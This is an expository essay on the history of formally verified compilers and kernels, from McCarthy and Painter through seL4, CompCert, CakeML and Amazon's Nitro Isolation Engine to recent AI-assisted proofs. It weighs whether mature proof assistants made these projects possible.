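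Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the CompCert passes that transform and optimise programs, where the other compilers had many of theirs. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which leaves less to go wrong. But the smaller number of optimisations can't fully explain the result, because Csmith found 11 wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM that appeared even with optimisation switched off. Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, recursive functions or function pointers, so the test gives no evidence about how CompCert handles them.

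John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later repeated the test on CompCert 2.0 and 2.1 with a million random programs each. He found no miscompilation, even with a new optimisation that copies functions into the places that call them. With their optimisers off, GCC failed on only one of the two million programs and Clang on none. On this test CompCert was no longer clearly more reliable than the unoptimised compilers, though it produced faster code. Leroy replied that Csmith had also found cases he had forgotten when adding 64-bit integers, where the compiler stopped with an internal error, which its theorem permits.

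### Industrial use

The group chose the PowerPC because it was popular in aircraft. Makers of flight software often switched off all compiler optimisations and reviewed samples of the assembly code by hand, so that they could trace each instruction back to the source. According to Blazy, companies in avionics and nuclear power adopted CompCert mainly because it gave them faster code without losing that traceability. AbsInt, a German company, has sold and supported CompCert since 2014.

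The verified part of CompCert has grown since the Csmith study. The release notes list a formal treatment of floating-point arithmetic in 2012, a verified type checker in 2015, and in 2021 verified handling of bit fields, which pack several values into one machine word. Some of the front end remained outside the proof, and a July 2023 release still fixed minor problems there.

CompCert passed qualification for the ATR 42/72's Multi-Function Computer in 2026, which for the first time let makers of critical avionics software count the use of a compiler towards certification. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that applicants can drop, reduce or automate some of the checks required by DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. In particular, CompCert helps them show that properties verified in the source code still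 hold in the compiled code. The semantic preservation theorem had covered the path from Clight to assembly since 2009, but turning it into evidence that regulators accept took "a huge effort", in the project's words.

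## Other kernels and compilers verified, before and since

By 2009, people had been trying to verify compilers for more than forty years and operating-system kernels for about thirty. Most projects before CompCert and seL4 either covered tiny programs or produced a system too slow to use. Later projects have produced a compiler with a proof about its own machine code, and the verified software that isolates customers from one another on some of Amazon's cloud servers.

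### The first compiler proofs

John McCarthy and James Painter published the first compiler proof in 1967, and they did it by hand. Their source language has only numbers, variables and addition. The target machine calculates in one register, the accumulator, and has numbered registers for storage. The compiler takes an expression and a number t, and may use the registers from t upwards for intermediate results:

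```
compile(n, t)       = li n                 put the number n in the accumulator
compile(x, t)       = load loc(x)          fetch the variable x from its register
compile(e1 + e2, t) = compile(e1, t)
                      sto t                save the accumulator in register t
                      compile(e2, t + 1)
                      add t                add register t to the accumulator
```

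If x is in register 1, y is in register 2 and t is 10, the expression x + (y + 3) becomes

```
load 1;  sto 10;  load 2;  sto 11;  li 3;  add 11;  add 10
```

McCarthy and Painter proved that running compile(e, t) leaves the value of e in the accumulator and changes no storage register below t, provided all variables are stored below t. The proof is by induction on the expression. For e1 + e2, the code for e1 puts its value in the accumulator, and `sto t` saves it in register t. By the induction hypothesis, the code for e2 changes no register below t + 1, so the saved value and the variables stay unchanged. The last instruction then adds the two values.

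This is semantic preservation for a language without loops, functions or input. In 1972 Robin Milner and Richard Weyhrauch moved on to a language with assignments, conditionals and while loops, which they compiled for a machine with a stack. They used Stanford LCF, the proof checker that kept whole proofs in memory. When their paper appeared, they had checked more than half of the proof by machine and expected no difficulty with the rest.

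### Operating-system kernels before seL4

Like seL4, the UCLA Secure Unix project of the late 1970s aimed to prove functional correctness by refinement. According to Klein and colleagues, the group finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in 5 person-years. It concluded that invariants dominated the proof effort, which the seL4 team also found thirty years later. The provers of the 1970s were of little help, and even pointers caused serious problems. To make the proof feasible, the UCLA group simplified its kernel, which made it about ten times slower.

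The Provably Secure Operating System, PSOS, dates from the same years. Its team focused on a formal design and never completed any substantial proof about an implementation. Ford Aerospace reused the design method for another secure operating system, KSOS, and two later projects drew on it.

The first completed proof about an implementation was for KIT, which William Bevier described in 1989. KIT is a kernel of 320 lines in the assembly language of an invented but realistic processor. It runs a fixed number of tasks, keeps them apart, and passes short messages between them. Leaving aside messages and the moments when KIT itself is running, the theorem is roughly that every task behaves as if it had a computer to itself. If view_i(s) is the part of the machine's state s that belongs to task i, then for every number of machine steps n there is a number k such that

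$$\mathit{view}_i(\mathit{run}(s, n)) = \mathit{run}_i(\mathit{view}_i(s), k).$$

KIT could not create tasks while running, let them share memory, or store files.

Bevier used the Boyer–Moore prover, by then well over a decade old. Its users describe everything, including processors, as recursive functions. The prover looks for a proof by itself, including any inductions, and the user guides it by choosing which lemmas to give it first. It has no LCF-style kernel, so the user has to trust all of its search code.

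Bevier's colleagues at Computational Logic Inc., a company in Texas, used the same prover to verify a whole stack of systems:

```
Micro-Gypsy            a small language resembling Pascal
   ↓ verified compiler
Piton                  an assembly language with a stack
   ↓ verified assembler and linker
FM8502 machine code
   ↓ verified processor design
logic gates
```

Each layer has its own formal semantics, and the theorem for one layer establishes what the next one assumes. A user who proves something about a Micro-Gypsy program therefore knows how the gates will behave. This removed the compiler and the processor design from the trusted base two decades before seL4 and CompCert. But the company had designed every layer itself, so the theorems did not apply to any language or processor that other people used. The company later had a successor to the FM8502 manufactured.

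### Weaker properties of real products

Some groups were able to verify systems closer to products because they proved less about them. David Hardin and colleagues verified the AAMP7, a microprocessor whose hardware divides memory and time among separate programs. Using ACL2, the successor to the Boyer–Moore prover, they proved that information flows between programs only where the configuration allows it. The divisions are fixed while the AAMP7 runs, which makes it simpler than a general-purpose microkernel. The proof concerns a detailed model of the design that closely resembles the processor's microcode, but people compared the two by eye.

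Around the same time, Green Hills had its Integrity kernel certified at a high level of the Common Criteria, and Constance Heitmeyer and colleagues reported on a certified kernel of about 3,000 lines for an embedded device. Both results establish data separation, meaning that one compartment cannot read or change another's data. This is weaker than functional correctness, because a kernel that never ran any program would satisfy it. Heitmeyer's group also did not produce a machine-checked proof about the C code.

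### Contemporaries of seL4

The German project Verisoft ran at about the same time as seL4 and also used Isabelle/HOL. It aimed to verify a complete system, from the processor through a compiler and an operating-system kernel up to application programs. The compiler was for the project's own Pascal-like language and did not optimise. Klein and colleagues credit Verisoft with showing that it is possible to verify such a stack and to reason about code at the assembly level, although some of its proofs were still unfinished in 2009. They also report that Verisoft accepted a slowdown of two orders of magnitude for its kernel, VAMOS, which was highly simplified and had single-level page tables. The verified processor was not in wide use.

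This is one team's judgement of its nearest competitor, but it shows how the two projects differed. The seL4 team assumed that the compiler and the processor were correct, so it could use GCC and ordinary ARM chips. The Verisoft team assumed much less and had to build its own compiler and processor.

The VFiasco project and its successor, Robin, tried to verify kernels written in C++. They built a precise model of a large part of the language but did not verify substantial parts of a kernel. C++ is larger and more complicated than the subset of C that the seL4 programmers agreed to use.

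### Leaving the proof to solvers

In 2009 Klein and colleagues considered proving the full functional correctness of a realistic microkernel to be beyond automatic techniques such as model checking. Within a decade, two projects had verified system software using SMT solvers for nearly all the detailed reasoning. Both made this possible by restricting the programs they verified.

Microsoft Research published Ironclad in 2014. It verified small security applications, such as a service that stores passwords in scrambled form, together with the operating-system code and libraries beneath them. The team wrote everything in Dafny, a language in which programmers annotate functions with conditions on their inputs and outputs, and loops with invariants. Dafny turns these annotations into formulas and passes them to the solver Z3. The compiler from Dafny to assembly did not have to be correct, because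 the tools also verified the assembly code it produced. The team gave up concurrency, and could not reuse existing code because everything had to be written in Dafny. Anyone who relies on the result must trust Z3 and the program that generates the formulas, both far larger than an LCF-style kernel.

Hyperkernel, built at the University of Washington and published in 2017, needs even less human proof. It is based on xv6, the small teaching system that Kaashoek and Zeldovich later verified with agents. Its designers changed the system calls so that none contains a loop whose length depends on the state. In Unix, for example, `dup` gives a program a second handle on an open file and searches a table for the lowest free entry. In Hyperkernel, the program must name the entry it wants, and the kernel only checks that that entry is free.

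Since each call now takes a limited number of steps, a tool can turn the whole call into one formula. Write I for the invariant, f for the effect of the call in the code, g for its effect in the specification, and α for the function that converts a state of the code into a state of the specification. The solver then looks for a state s with

$$I(s)\ \land\ \alpha(f(s)) \neq g(\alpha(s)).$$

If no such state exists, the code agrees with the specification. A second formula checks that the call preserves I. Checking all 50 system calls took about 15 minutes. The method works only if people can redesign the interface, which rules out most existing systems. Hyperkernel runs on a single processor core.

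People who kept using proof assistants could verify more complicated programs. Zhong Shao's group at Yale verified a version of CertiKOS in Coq in 2016. This kernel has 6,500 lines of C and assembly and runs on several cores at once, with separate locks for different data structures, whereas the seL4 proof covers only one core. The Yale group compiled its C code with a modified version of CompCert, so its theorem covers the assembly code too. The seL4 team had tried the same approach without success. The Yale group had written its kernel and its model of C with CompCert in mind.

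CompCert was also a starting point for other research. Wang and colleagues cite CompCertTSO (2013), which handles programs whose threads share memory, and CompCertM (2020), which supports linking C code with hand-written assembly.

### CakeML, a compiler that compiles itself

People run CompCert by compiling its extracted OCaml code with a compiler that, as Paulson points out, nobody had verified. CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of ML, closes this gap. It is written and verified in HOL4, and Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens published the first complete version in 2014. Paulson traces it to the ARM6 project because it relies on Myreen's methods for translating between machine code and functions in logic.

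Compiler writers often "bootstrap" a compiler by using it to compile its own source code. CakeML's developers do this inside HOL4 to produce a theorem. The compiler starts as an ordinary mathematical function in HOL4 that takes a source program and returns machine code.

1. The developers prove that for every CakeML program p, the machine code compile(p) behaves as p does, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.
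2. A tool translates the function *compile* into a CakeML program P. It also proves that P, given the text of a program, outputs the result of *compile* for that program.
3. HOL4 works out what *compile* returns when its input is P itself. The answer is a long list of numbers M, and HOL4 proves the theorem compile(P) = M.
4. The theorem from the first step holds for all programs, so it holds for P. Therefore M behaves as P does, and by the second step M computes the function *compile*.

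M is the machine code of a CakeML compiler, and the final theorem is about M itself. The developers used no other compiler to produce M. The third step is slow because HOL4's kernel, unlike an ordinary compiler, has to justify each step of the calculation, but the developers need to do it only once for each version.

Users still have to trust HOL4, the formal semantics of the CakeML language, the model of the processor, and the small amount of code that loads M into memory and connects it to the operating system. CakeML also relies on a garbage collector, which makes it unsuitable for real-time systems, and these mattered to CompCert's users. Needing a garbage collector was also one reason the seL4 team did not run its Haskell program directly. CompCert cannot directly compile itself as CakeML does, because it compiles C but is not written in C.

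CertiCoq, a compiler for Coq's own functions that is verified in Coq, attacks the same gap from Coq's side.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines on one computer, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Amazon announced in December 2025 that it had verified part of its hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine, in Isabelle/HOL. The engine runs on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors.

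#### A smaller program to verify

Besides isolating virtual machines, Amazon's existing hypervisor schedules them, controls devices and handles business logic, and it was not designed for verification. Amazon therefore moved the isolation work into a new, smaller program. The design follows John Rushby's 1981 idea of a separation kernel, which enforces the boundaries between compartments but does not decide what the compartments should be. The rest of the hypervisor is now unprivileged and must use the engine for any operation that touches a customer's data, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*.

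The engine's most important job is to manage the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. It must reject any request from the hypervisor to put the same private page into two customers' tables. A bug elsewhere in the hypervisor should therefore not expose anyone's data. Such a bug could still stop a customer's machine from running, because the hypervisor controls which machines run and when, and the published security theorems cover only confidentiality and integrity.

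#### How the proof works

The programmers wrote the engine in Rust, whose compiler already prevents many memory errors. The proof covers a subset of Rust that the team calls μRust, which leaves out features that are hard to reason about, such as choosing at run time which version of a function to call. As in the seL4 proof, each program becomes a function in Isabelle's logic.

Every function has a contract, a Hoare triple whose two conditions are written in separation logic. To prove a contract, Isabelle calculates a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees the desired result. For the expression x + y on 32-bit numbers, it is

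$$x + y < 2^{32},$$

because otherwise the addition would overflow. The team then shows that the contract's starting condition implies this one. The contracts also require every function to finish, so a program that satisfies its contract has no memory errors, no run-time errors and no endless loops.

Even simple behaviour needs a long formal contract. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that sends the engine a request to switch it on. The processor must already be on to send the request, so the engine returns the error code `AlreadyOn` and changes nothing else. The contract has to describe all the earlier checks that the request must have passed and every part of the state that stays the same.

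Confidentiality needs a different kind of theorem, because it concerns pairs of executions. Write s ≈ t if an observer cannot tell the states s and t apart, and let s′ and t′ be the states after one step of the system. The theorem is roughly

$$s \approx t \implies s' \approx t'.$$

Suppose two machines each have a public register containing 0, and a private register that contains 0 in one machine and 1 in the other. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. If both run the instruction "if the private register is 1, set the public register to 1", their public registers will differ, and the observer will learn what the private registers contained. The theorem rules out steps that leak information in this way, except for information that a virtual machine is allowed to release.

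The team proved this for a simplified description of the engine that treats each request as a single step, then used refinement to connect that description to the detailed contracts. The method is close to seL4's, but the team had to build the μRust semantics, the separation logic and special proof automation on top of Isabelle. The team published these as a library, AutoCorrode. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that Isabelle could rerun the quarter-million-line proof in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. The reasons it gives for choosing Isabelle include automation, readable proofs and the ability to handle "truly gigantic subgoals".

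#### Size and coverage

The announcement that Paulson quotes, from 4 December 2025, reports 260,000 lines of Isabelle after three years' work. By 2026 there were about 330,000 lines, according to the abstract of a conference talk by Chong, Dockins and colleagues. The abstract has eleven authors, so the work probably took many more than three person-years.

Amazon's descriptions of what the proof covers are not quite consistent. The announcement of 4 December says the team had verified "a core subset" of the engine. Five days later, Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, told researchers that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". The 2026 abstract repeats the broader wording but then lists the operations covered so far, and the list supports the narrower claim.

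| Part of the system | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests that manage virtual machines | core requests verified |
| Power management for virtual machines | verified |
| Handling of failed memory accesses and similar faults | partly verified |
| Device management and virtual interrupt controller | planned |
| Locks and other tools for coordinating processor cores | verified separately, with Iris and Verus |
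| Rust compiler and hardware | assumed correct |

Because of the entry about locks, the overall argument, like seL4's proof for binary code, is not a single theorem in one proof assistant. The correctness of the Rust compiler is a larger assumption. Amazon's theorem covers only the source code, whereas the seL4 team removed GCC from its trusted base in some configurations. Amazon's team also tests the engine, partly with programs that Isabelle generates from the specifications.

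Amazon calls the result the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. The qualifier "commercial" matters because Columbia University had already verified a hypervisor called SeKVM. Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* also claims a first for that system, a mathematical guarantee of security for virtual machines in the cloud. The Columbia group had used a similar design, splitting KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, into a small verified core and a large part that nobody has to trust. Amazon's contribution is mainly that the verified code runs by default on servers that customers rent.

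All the detailed accounts of the proof come from Amazon or from people who worked on it. Paulson, who is one of them, says he is biased. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. seL4 and CompCert are easier to assess, because anyone can download their proofs and run them.

### Kernels and compilers verified with AI agents

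The xv6 proof by Kaashoek and Zeldovich is newer than the first version of Amazon's and covers the hardware in more detail. It starts from the official formal model of the RISC-V processor, written in the Sail language. The model divides a single instruction into several smaller steps, so another core may change a page table while the processor is partway through reading it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, devices and power failures. Their theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled system, so they do not have to trust a C compiler. It also covers start-up code, which seL4's proof leaves out.

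The top-level theorem describes what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. If the user saves a word in a file and restarts the computer, a later command that reads the file must not print a different word. The theorem covers the kernel, the shell and several other programs. It applies only to certain commands, but a reader can judge whether it states what a user wants without learning how page tables work.

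Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the version of xv6 that students use, with bug fixes and a few small changes. They had not designed it for verification, whereas the seL4 team designed its kernel around the proof, for instance by keeping interrupts disabled most of the time. xv6 allows interrupts inside the kernel and runs on eight cores in the model. The work also exposed a bug in the official RISC-V model. If nobody had noticed it, the theorem would have been about a processor slightly different from the intended one, as happened with CompCert's description of the PowerPC.

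The theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything. A kernel that froze immediately after starting would satisfy it. The researchers point out that running xv6 shows that it responds, but a test cannot show that it always will. The seL4 proof does establish that every system call returns. The xv6 proof also includes no confidentiality theorem like those for seL4 and Nitro.

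The CertiCoq compiler allows a fairly direct comparison between people and an agent. It has two alternative passes that make the order of calculations explicit. Experts had spent several months proving one of them correct, in 5,300 lines of Coq. The other, the translation to administrative normal form, names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x) in f(y)". In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Code prove this second pass correct. The agent produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, with guidance from a person who wrote none of the proof. It used the experts' proof as a template, so part of the problem was already solved, but it had to adapt the argument because the two passes differ in important technical ways.

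*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim so far. It describes a stack much like the one from Computational Logic Inc., from application code through a verified compiler down to a RISC-V processor. Hickey, the sole researcher, directed a small group of AI agents through ordinary consumer subscriptions and reports that the work took five weeks. The agents wrote the entire processor design, which was then sent for manufacture, and no person reviewed the proofs. Lean checks the mathematical parts, and a SAT solver compares circuit descriptions at the boundary with the hardware.

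Hickey states the guarantees link by link, so a mismatch between two neighbouring statements could undermine the overall guarantee even if each proof is correct. Hickey reserves human attention for the statements and designs, where such a mismatch would be. Hickey also calls the checker an "incorruptible referee". That is too strong, because weeks before the preprint's date of August 2026, a false proof about the Collatz conjecture had passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker.

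## Was tool maturity the precondition?

The maturity thesis is the claim that seL4 and CompCert became possible mainly because proof assistants had matured, not because of new theory. It can mean at least four different things.

| Mature tools were | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| necessary | nobody could have finished the proofs without them | a comparable proof made with immature tools |
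| sufficient | any serious team that had them could have finished | a serious team that had them and did not finish |
| the last condition to be met | everything else was ready earlier | another indispensable ingredient that came later |
| a saving | the proofs were possible before, at a higher price | proofs that cost as much with new tools as with old ones |

Mature tools were not enough on their own. The VFiasco project began in November 2001 and used PVS, a proof assistant of about the same generation as Isabelle/HOL. Klein's *Operating System Verification* (2009) reports that its successor, Robin, ended in April 2008 with about 70% of a high-level specification and no significant part of the code verified. The Coyotos project set out in 2004 to verify a microkernel and began by designing a new programming language for it. Five years later it had published no verification results for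 the kernel. Both groups could use mature tools, but both also took on a programming language that itself required substantial research.

### The argument for the thesis

The case that mature tools were necessary has four premises:

1. Earlier attempts failed for want of tools.
2. By about 2005 the tools had what had been missing.
3. People already knew the theory that the proofs needed.
4. Nothing else explains why both proofs arrived when they did.

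Members of the seL4 team argued much of this in June 2005, two months after their proof began. In *OS Verification*, Tuch, Klein and Heiser wrote that rudimentary tools had forced earlier kernel proofs to stop at the design, but that theorem provers had since improved dramatically and people had used them to verify microprocessors, compilers and JavaCard, a platform for programs on smart cards. Klein traces the argument back to the UCLA Secure Unix group, which in its final report called its code proofs painful and tedious and advised others to wait for better machine aids. The kernel projects of the 2000s started from the premise that the tools had become good enough.

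Leroy similarly describes compiler proof, in *Compiler verification for fun and profit*, as an old idea that took a long time to scale to realistic compilers. In *Formally verifying a compiler* (2016), he adds that the fundamental ideas of program verification date from the 1960s and 1970s and remained theoretical for a long time before people built them into tools.

The best evidence for the thesis is a forecast. Before the main project, the team ran a pilot on L4, an existing microkernel. They verified a version of the part that maps memory pages between address spaces, about 5% of the source code. The pilot took 1.5 person-years and produced 14,000 lines of specifications and proofs. Tuch and colleagues predicted that a full verification would take about 20 person-years, including work on tools, and the team reported 20 in 2009. The pilot produced about 9,300 lines per person-year and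 the full project about 10,000, although the full proof was fourteen times longer. Effort is hard to forecast when a project depends on a future theoretical breakthrough, so the forecast's accuracy suggests that the team already had most of what it needed.

However, the match is less impressive than it looks, because the forecast was for L4 and the team verified a new kernel that it had designed for the purpose. The team could also adjust the scope to the budget. Klein and colleagues say they left out start-up code and some hardware details to achieve as much as possible with the available resources.

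### Did earlier attempts fail for want of tools?

UCLA Secure Unix fits the claim best. The group already used refinement, as the seL4 team later would, but its verification tool, XIVUS, could not handle pointers, and the group had to write the kernel in a simplified form of Pascal. But better software alone might not have solved the pointer problem, which was partly due to a lack of theory.

The other early projects fit this explanation less well. They stopped short of what seL4 achieved, but a full proof of the code was not their goal. The PSOS team designed a whole operating system in 17 layers, with the lowest six intended for hardware, and never undertook proofs about code. Honeywell built SCOMP, which *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* calls the first commercially available formally verified operating system, to meet class A1 of the US Department of Defense's security criteria, which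 required formal specification and verification of the design.

William Bevier did complete a proof about the code of a tiny kernel, KIT, in 1989. Klein says it showed that the amount of detail in an operating system is no obstacle to verification in principle. No one seriously tried to verify a larger kernel for more than a decade afterwards. Klein's explanation is that the work seemed prohibitively expensive and the tools seemed inadequate. This is plausible, but a loss of interest or funding would have produced the same gap. The claim that earlier attempts failed because the tools were inadequate therefore rests mainly on the evidence from UCLA and the judgement of people in the field.

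### Had the tools caught up by 2005?

The claim that large verifications required mature tools is true by definition if the only sign of a tool's maturity is that someone has completed a large proof with it. Estimates of when the tools matured also differ. Paulson writes that "several reasonably mature and powerful systems" existed twenty years after Edinburgh LCF, which would be about 1995. If that is right, something other than tool maturity must explain why another ten years passed before the seL4 proof began.

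The pilot is a better test, because the team ran it before the main proof. Tuch and colleagues found Isabelle well documented, reasonably easy to use and mature enough for large projects. Harvey Tuch, a junior PhD student with experience of building kernels, could do productive proofs in Isabelle within two months. But the team had a reason to be optimistic, because it was trying to persuade people that the full project was feasible.

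Earlier work had shown that proof assistants could handle either a large system or a detailed model. The VerifiCard project modelled the full JavaCard platform, including its compiler, but not at the level of a C implementation. Bevier verified actual machine instructions, but only about 300 of them. The seL4 verification needed that kind of detail for 8,700 lines of C.

One important tool, Norbert Schirmer's general environment for verifying imperative programs in Isabelle, was published only just in time, between 2004 and 2006. Users can adapt it to different programming languages. It contains a Hoare logic and formal semantics at two levels of detail, with proofs that connect them. According to Klein, both the seL4 team and its German contemporary Verisoft used it as their main technology for verifying code. The seL4 team still spent 9 person-years on its own tools and frameworks.

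In 2005 Isabelle lacked some of what the proof required, but it was good enough for people to build the rest in a few years. Coq was in a similar position when work on CompCert began, since it had no libraries of efficient data structures.

### Was the theory already known?

Tony Hoare published his logic for programs in 1969. Its rule for assignment says that, to show that Q holds after `x = e`, one checks that Q with e in place of x holds before:

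$$\{Q[e/x]\}\ \ x = e\ \ \{Q\}$$

The rule works only if an assignment to x changes nothing else, which may not be true when a program uses pointers. Suppose `*q` is 5 and the program executes `*p = 3`. The statement "`*q` is 5" doesn't mention `*p`, so someone applying the rule carelessly would conclude that it still holds. But if p and q are the same address, `*q` is now 3. The proof therefore needs the extra condition p ≠ q. With n separate objects there are n(n − 1)/2 such conditions, or 4,950 for a hundred objects. In C, two areas of memory can also partly overlap, so comparing their starting addresses isn't enough.

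Separation logic builds these conditions into its notation. If p ↦ 2 means that address p holds 2, the assignment `*p = 3` turns

$$(p \mapsto 2) * (q \mapsto 5)\quad\text{into}\quad (p \mapsto 3) * (q \mapsto 5).$$

In separation logic, a proof needs no separate argument that the pointers p and q differ, because ∗ already means that they point to separate parts of memory. The logic dates from about 2000, too late for the UCLA kernel project or for anyone who might have tried to verify a kernel in 1995.

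There was no complete formal semantics for C either. Michael Norrish formalised much of the language in HOL in a 1998 thesis, and later worked on the seL4 proof. Klein wrote in 2009 that Norrish had come close but that no semantics yet covered all of C.

| Theory | Date | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Hoare logic | 1969 | used for seL4 |
| Refinement by simulation | in use by the late 1970s | used for both |
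| Formal semantics for much of C | 1998 | forerunner of seL4's C semantics |
| Separation logic | about 2000 | part of seL4's framework |
| seL4's memory model | 2007–2008 | built for seL4 |
| CompCert's memory model | 2008 | built for CompCert |

The premise that people already knew the necessary theory is therefore false as stated. The teams worked out both memory models after choosing their proof assistants, which also counts against the claim that mature tools were the last condition to be met.

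Someone who thinks tool maturity was the precondition can reply that little theory was missing. Tuch was a junior PhD student in June 2005 and finished a thesis on memory models for C in August 2008. A project can develop that much theory as it goes, but not a proof assistant, and Isabelle had by then taken almost twenty years. Separation logic was also more of a convenience than a necessity, since one can state without it that objects do not overlap. CompCert's passes needed only elementary proof methods once its languages and memory model were defined.

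This reply is convincing about scale, but it replaces the original premise with a weaker one, that the theory was close enough to complete for a project to supply the rest.

### Could something else explain the timing?

Tuch and colleagues argued that kernel verification had become feasible because both better provers and small, fast kernels had arrived. For years many people had considered microkernels too slow. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, raised this objection in 1992, because a microkernel has to pass so many messages between separately protected programs. Jochen Liedtke's L4 microkernel had removed most of that overhead by 1995, and by Klein's account a commercial version ran on 100 million phones in 2009.

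Tool maturity is a better candidate for a common cause of the kernel proof and CompCert than commercial demand or the arrival of fast microkernels. Commercial demand may explain why an institute would pay for a kernel proof in 2005, but fast microkernels had existed for ten years by then, and they have nothing to do with the timing of CompCert.

Both projects also designed their programs with the proof in mind. Klein and colleagues call the freedom to rearrange code in discussion with the kernel's designers "essential to complete the verification in the available time". The CompCert team wrote the compiler from scratch along with its proof and, as Leroy stresses, did not try to verify an existing one.

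Design for proof is a serious rival explanation, since it may have been as necessary as good tools. But it was not new. The UCLA group had already concluded that developers must build a system with verification in mind, and Bevier kept KIT deliberately simple. Design for proof therefore doesn't explain why success came in 2009 rather than 1980. The xv6 proof of 2026 covered a kernel not designed for verification, so stronger tools can partly replace a convenient design.

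The people involved are harder to discount. Tuch and colleagues insisted that verifying an operating-system kernel takes some people with long experience of formal methods and others who understand every design decision in the kernel. In the seL4 project the two groups worked side by side. Leroy helped build both CompCert and the part of Coq's kernel that evaluates functions. Mature tools may help such teams form, by attracting funding and letting newcomers learn quickly, but they don't keep a team together for four years. Money alone was not decisive either. Verisoft received €14.8 million and spent an estimated 30 person-years on its public part, and Isabelle had checked about 75% of that part's proofs when Klein wrote. CompCert had taken only 3 person-years by 2009.

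Faster computers could explain the timing of both projects just as well as better software. According to Paulson, users of proof assistants in the mid-1990s had 100 MHz machines, some with 64 MB of memory. By 2009, ordinary desktop processors ran at 2 to 3 GHz. Large verifications need a capable prover, but they also need a computer fast enough that rechecking a proof doesn't take a week. Hardware and software improved together, so the history of these two projects cannot show how much each contributed. Hardware was probably less important for CompCert, whose proof was shorter and, in Leroy's words, used "low automation".

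### Did the LCF design matter?

Tuch and colleagues credit the progress to ACL2, Coq, PVS, HOL and Isabelle, but only some of these are LCF-style. Klein classes PVS and ACL2 among the tools that people trust because their developers built them carefully, not because a small kernel checks every step. Large verifications are possible without such a kernel. Bevier verified KIT in the Boyer–Moore prover, ACL2's predecessor, and Verisoft verified its processor in PVS before moving the description of the instruction set to Isabelle.

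The LCF design could still have helped seL4. The team wrote a lot of its own automation, and Isabelle's kernel prevented mistakes in it from producing false theorems. But this made the finished proof more trustworthy rather than easier to complete. Klein points out that a bug in a prover usually stops people from proving something true, and that someone soon notices if complicated theorems suddenly become easy. LCF's original advantage was that it could discard proofs to save memory. This mattered less by 2009, and CompCert's proof succeeded even though Coq kept its proof terms.

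The logic may have mattered more than the kernel. The Boyer–Moore logic has no explicit "for all" or "there exists", so Bevier had to rephrase KIT's main theorem to avoid saying that a matching number of steps exists. seL4's specifications are functions that return sets of possible outcomes, and its invariants range over every object in memory. Higher-order logic expresses both directly, but this advantage doesn't depend on an LCF-style kernel, since PVS offers higher-order logic without one.

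Tuch and colleagues said Isabelle suited them because of its maturity, documentation and interface, and because they could extend the open-source tool and work with its developers. They did not mention the kernel. No two of these projects differ only in the design of their prover, so the LCF design could have had a small effect, but the evidence favours maturity of some kind as the precondition.

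### The seL4 proof in the Isabelle of 1995

Imagine a team in 1995 that had seL4's design, its C code and all the theory of 2005, but only the Isabelle and computers of 1995.

| Feature | 1995 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order logic | yes, but recent | yes |
| Simplifier and classical reasoner | yes | yes, much improved |
| Linear arithmetic | no | yes |
| Negative numbers | uncertain | yes |
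| Structured proofs in Isar | no | yes |
| Proof General | no | yes |
| Counterexample finders | no | yes |
| Schirmer's environment | no | partly published |

The missing libraries would have slowed the project but not stopped it. John Harrison built the real numbers and much of analysis in HOL during his PhD, which ended in 1996. Integers and machine words should have been no harder. Without counterexample finders, people would have wasted more effort on false lemmas, and without Proof General they would have had to keep track of long scripts themselves.

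Memory would have been a tighter limit. The 2009 proof has 200,000 lines, so a machine with 64 MB would have had about 335 bytes per line. That memory would also have had to hold Isabelle and about 33,000 lines of definitions for the three descriptions of the microkernel. Isabelle would not have had to store the proof steps, and the team could have loaded only part of the development at a time. But the invariants depend on each other and concern the whole microkernel, which limits how far the team could have divided the development. A well-funded laboratory could have bought a larger machine.

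Processor speed would have affected everyday work. An hour of checking at 2.5 GHz would take 25 hours at 100 MHz, and longer if the newer processor also does more per cycle. Klein and colleagues report no checking times for the 2009 proof, so it is unclear how many hours of checking it needed. The proof also had to be rechecked as it changed. Repairing it after the addition of reply capabilities took about a person-year on the computers of the 2000s. If each attempt had taken a day instead of an hour, the same change could have taken several times as long.

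The proof would have been possible in principle despite these obstacles. At half the speed, it would have taken the team 40 person-years, not far above what Verisoft spent. At a fifth of the speed, it would have taken 100, and few research institutes could have kept a team together for that long. The actual slowdown is unknown, but it would have been larger for a real team in 1995, which would also have lacked the theory of 2005.

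The counterfactual therefore supports the claim that mature tools reduced costs more clearly than the claim that they were strictly necessary. Tuch and colleagues made a similar point in 2005, when they wrote of lower costs and a lower threshold of feasibility. For a proof as large as seL4's, a big enough saving can determine whether anyone attempts it. Costs were also expected to keep falling. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) estimated that a similar proof would cost about $200 per line of code, compared with $362 for seL4.

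## What can be proved about an AI system

The seL4 and CompCert theorems concern programs whose programmers could explain every line. A neural network consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. Usually nobody knows what a particular parameter is for. A theorem about an AI system could concern the ordinary software that runs the network, the network as a mathematical function, or the effect of its outputs on the world.

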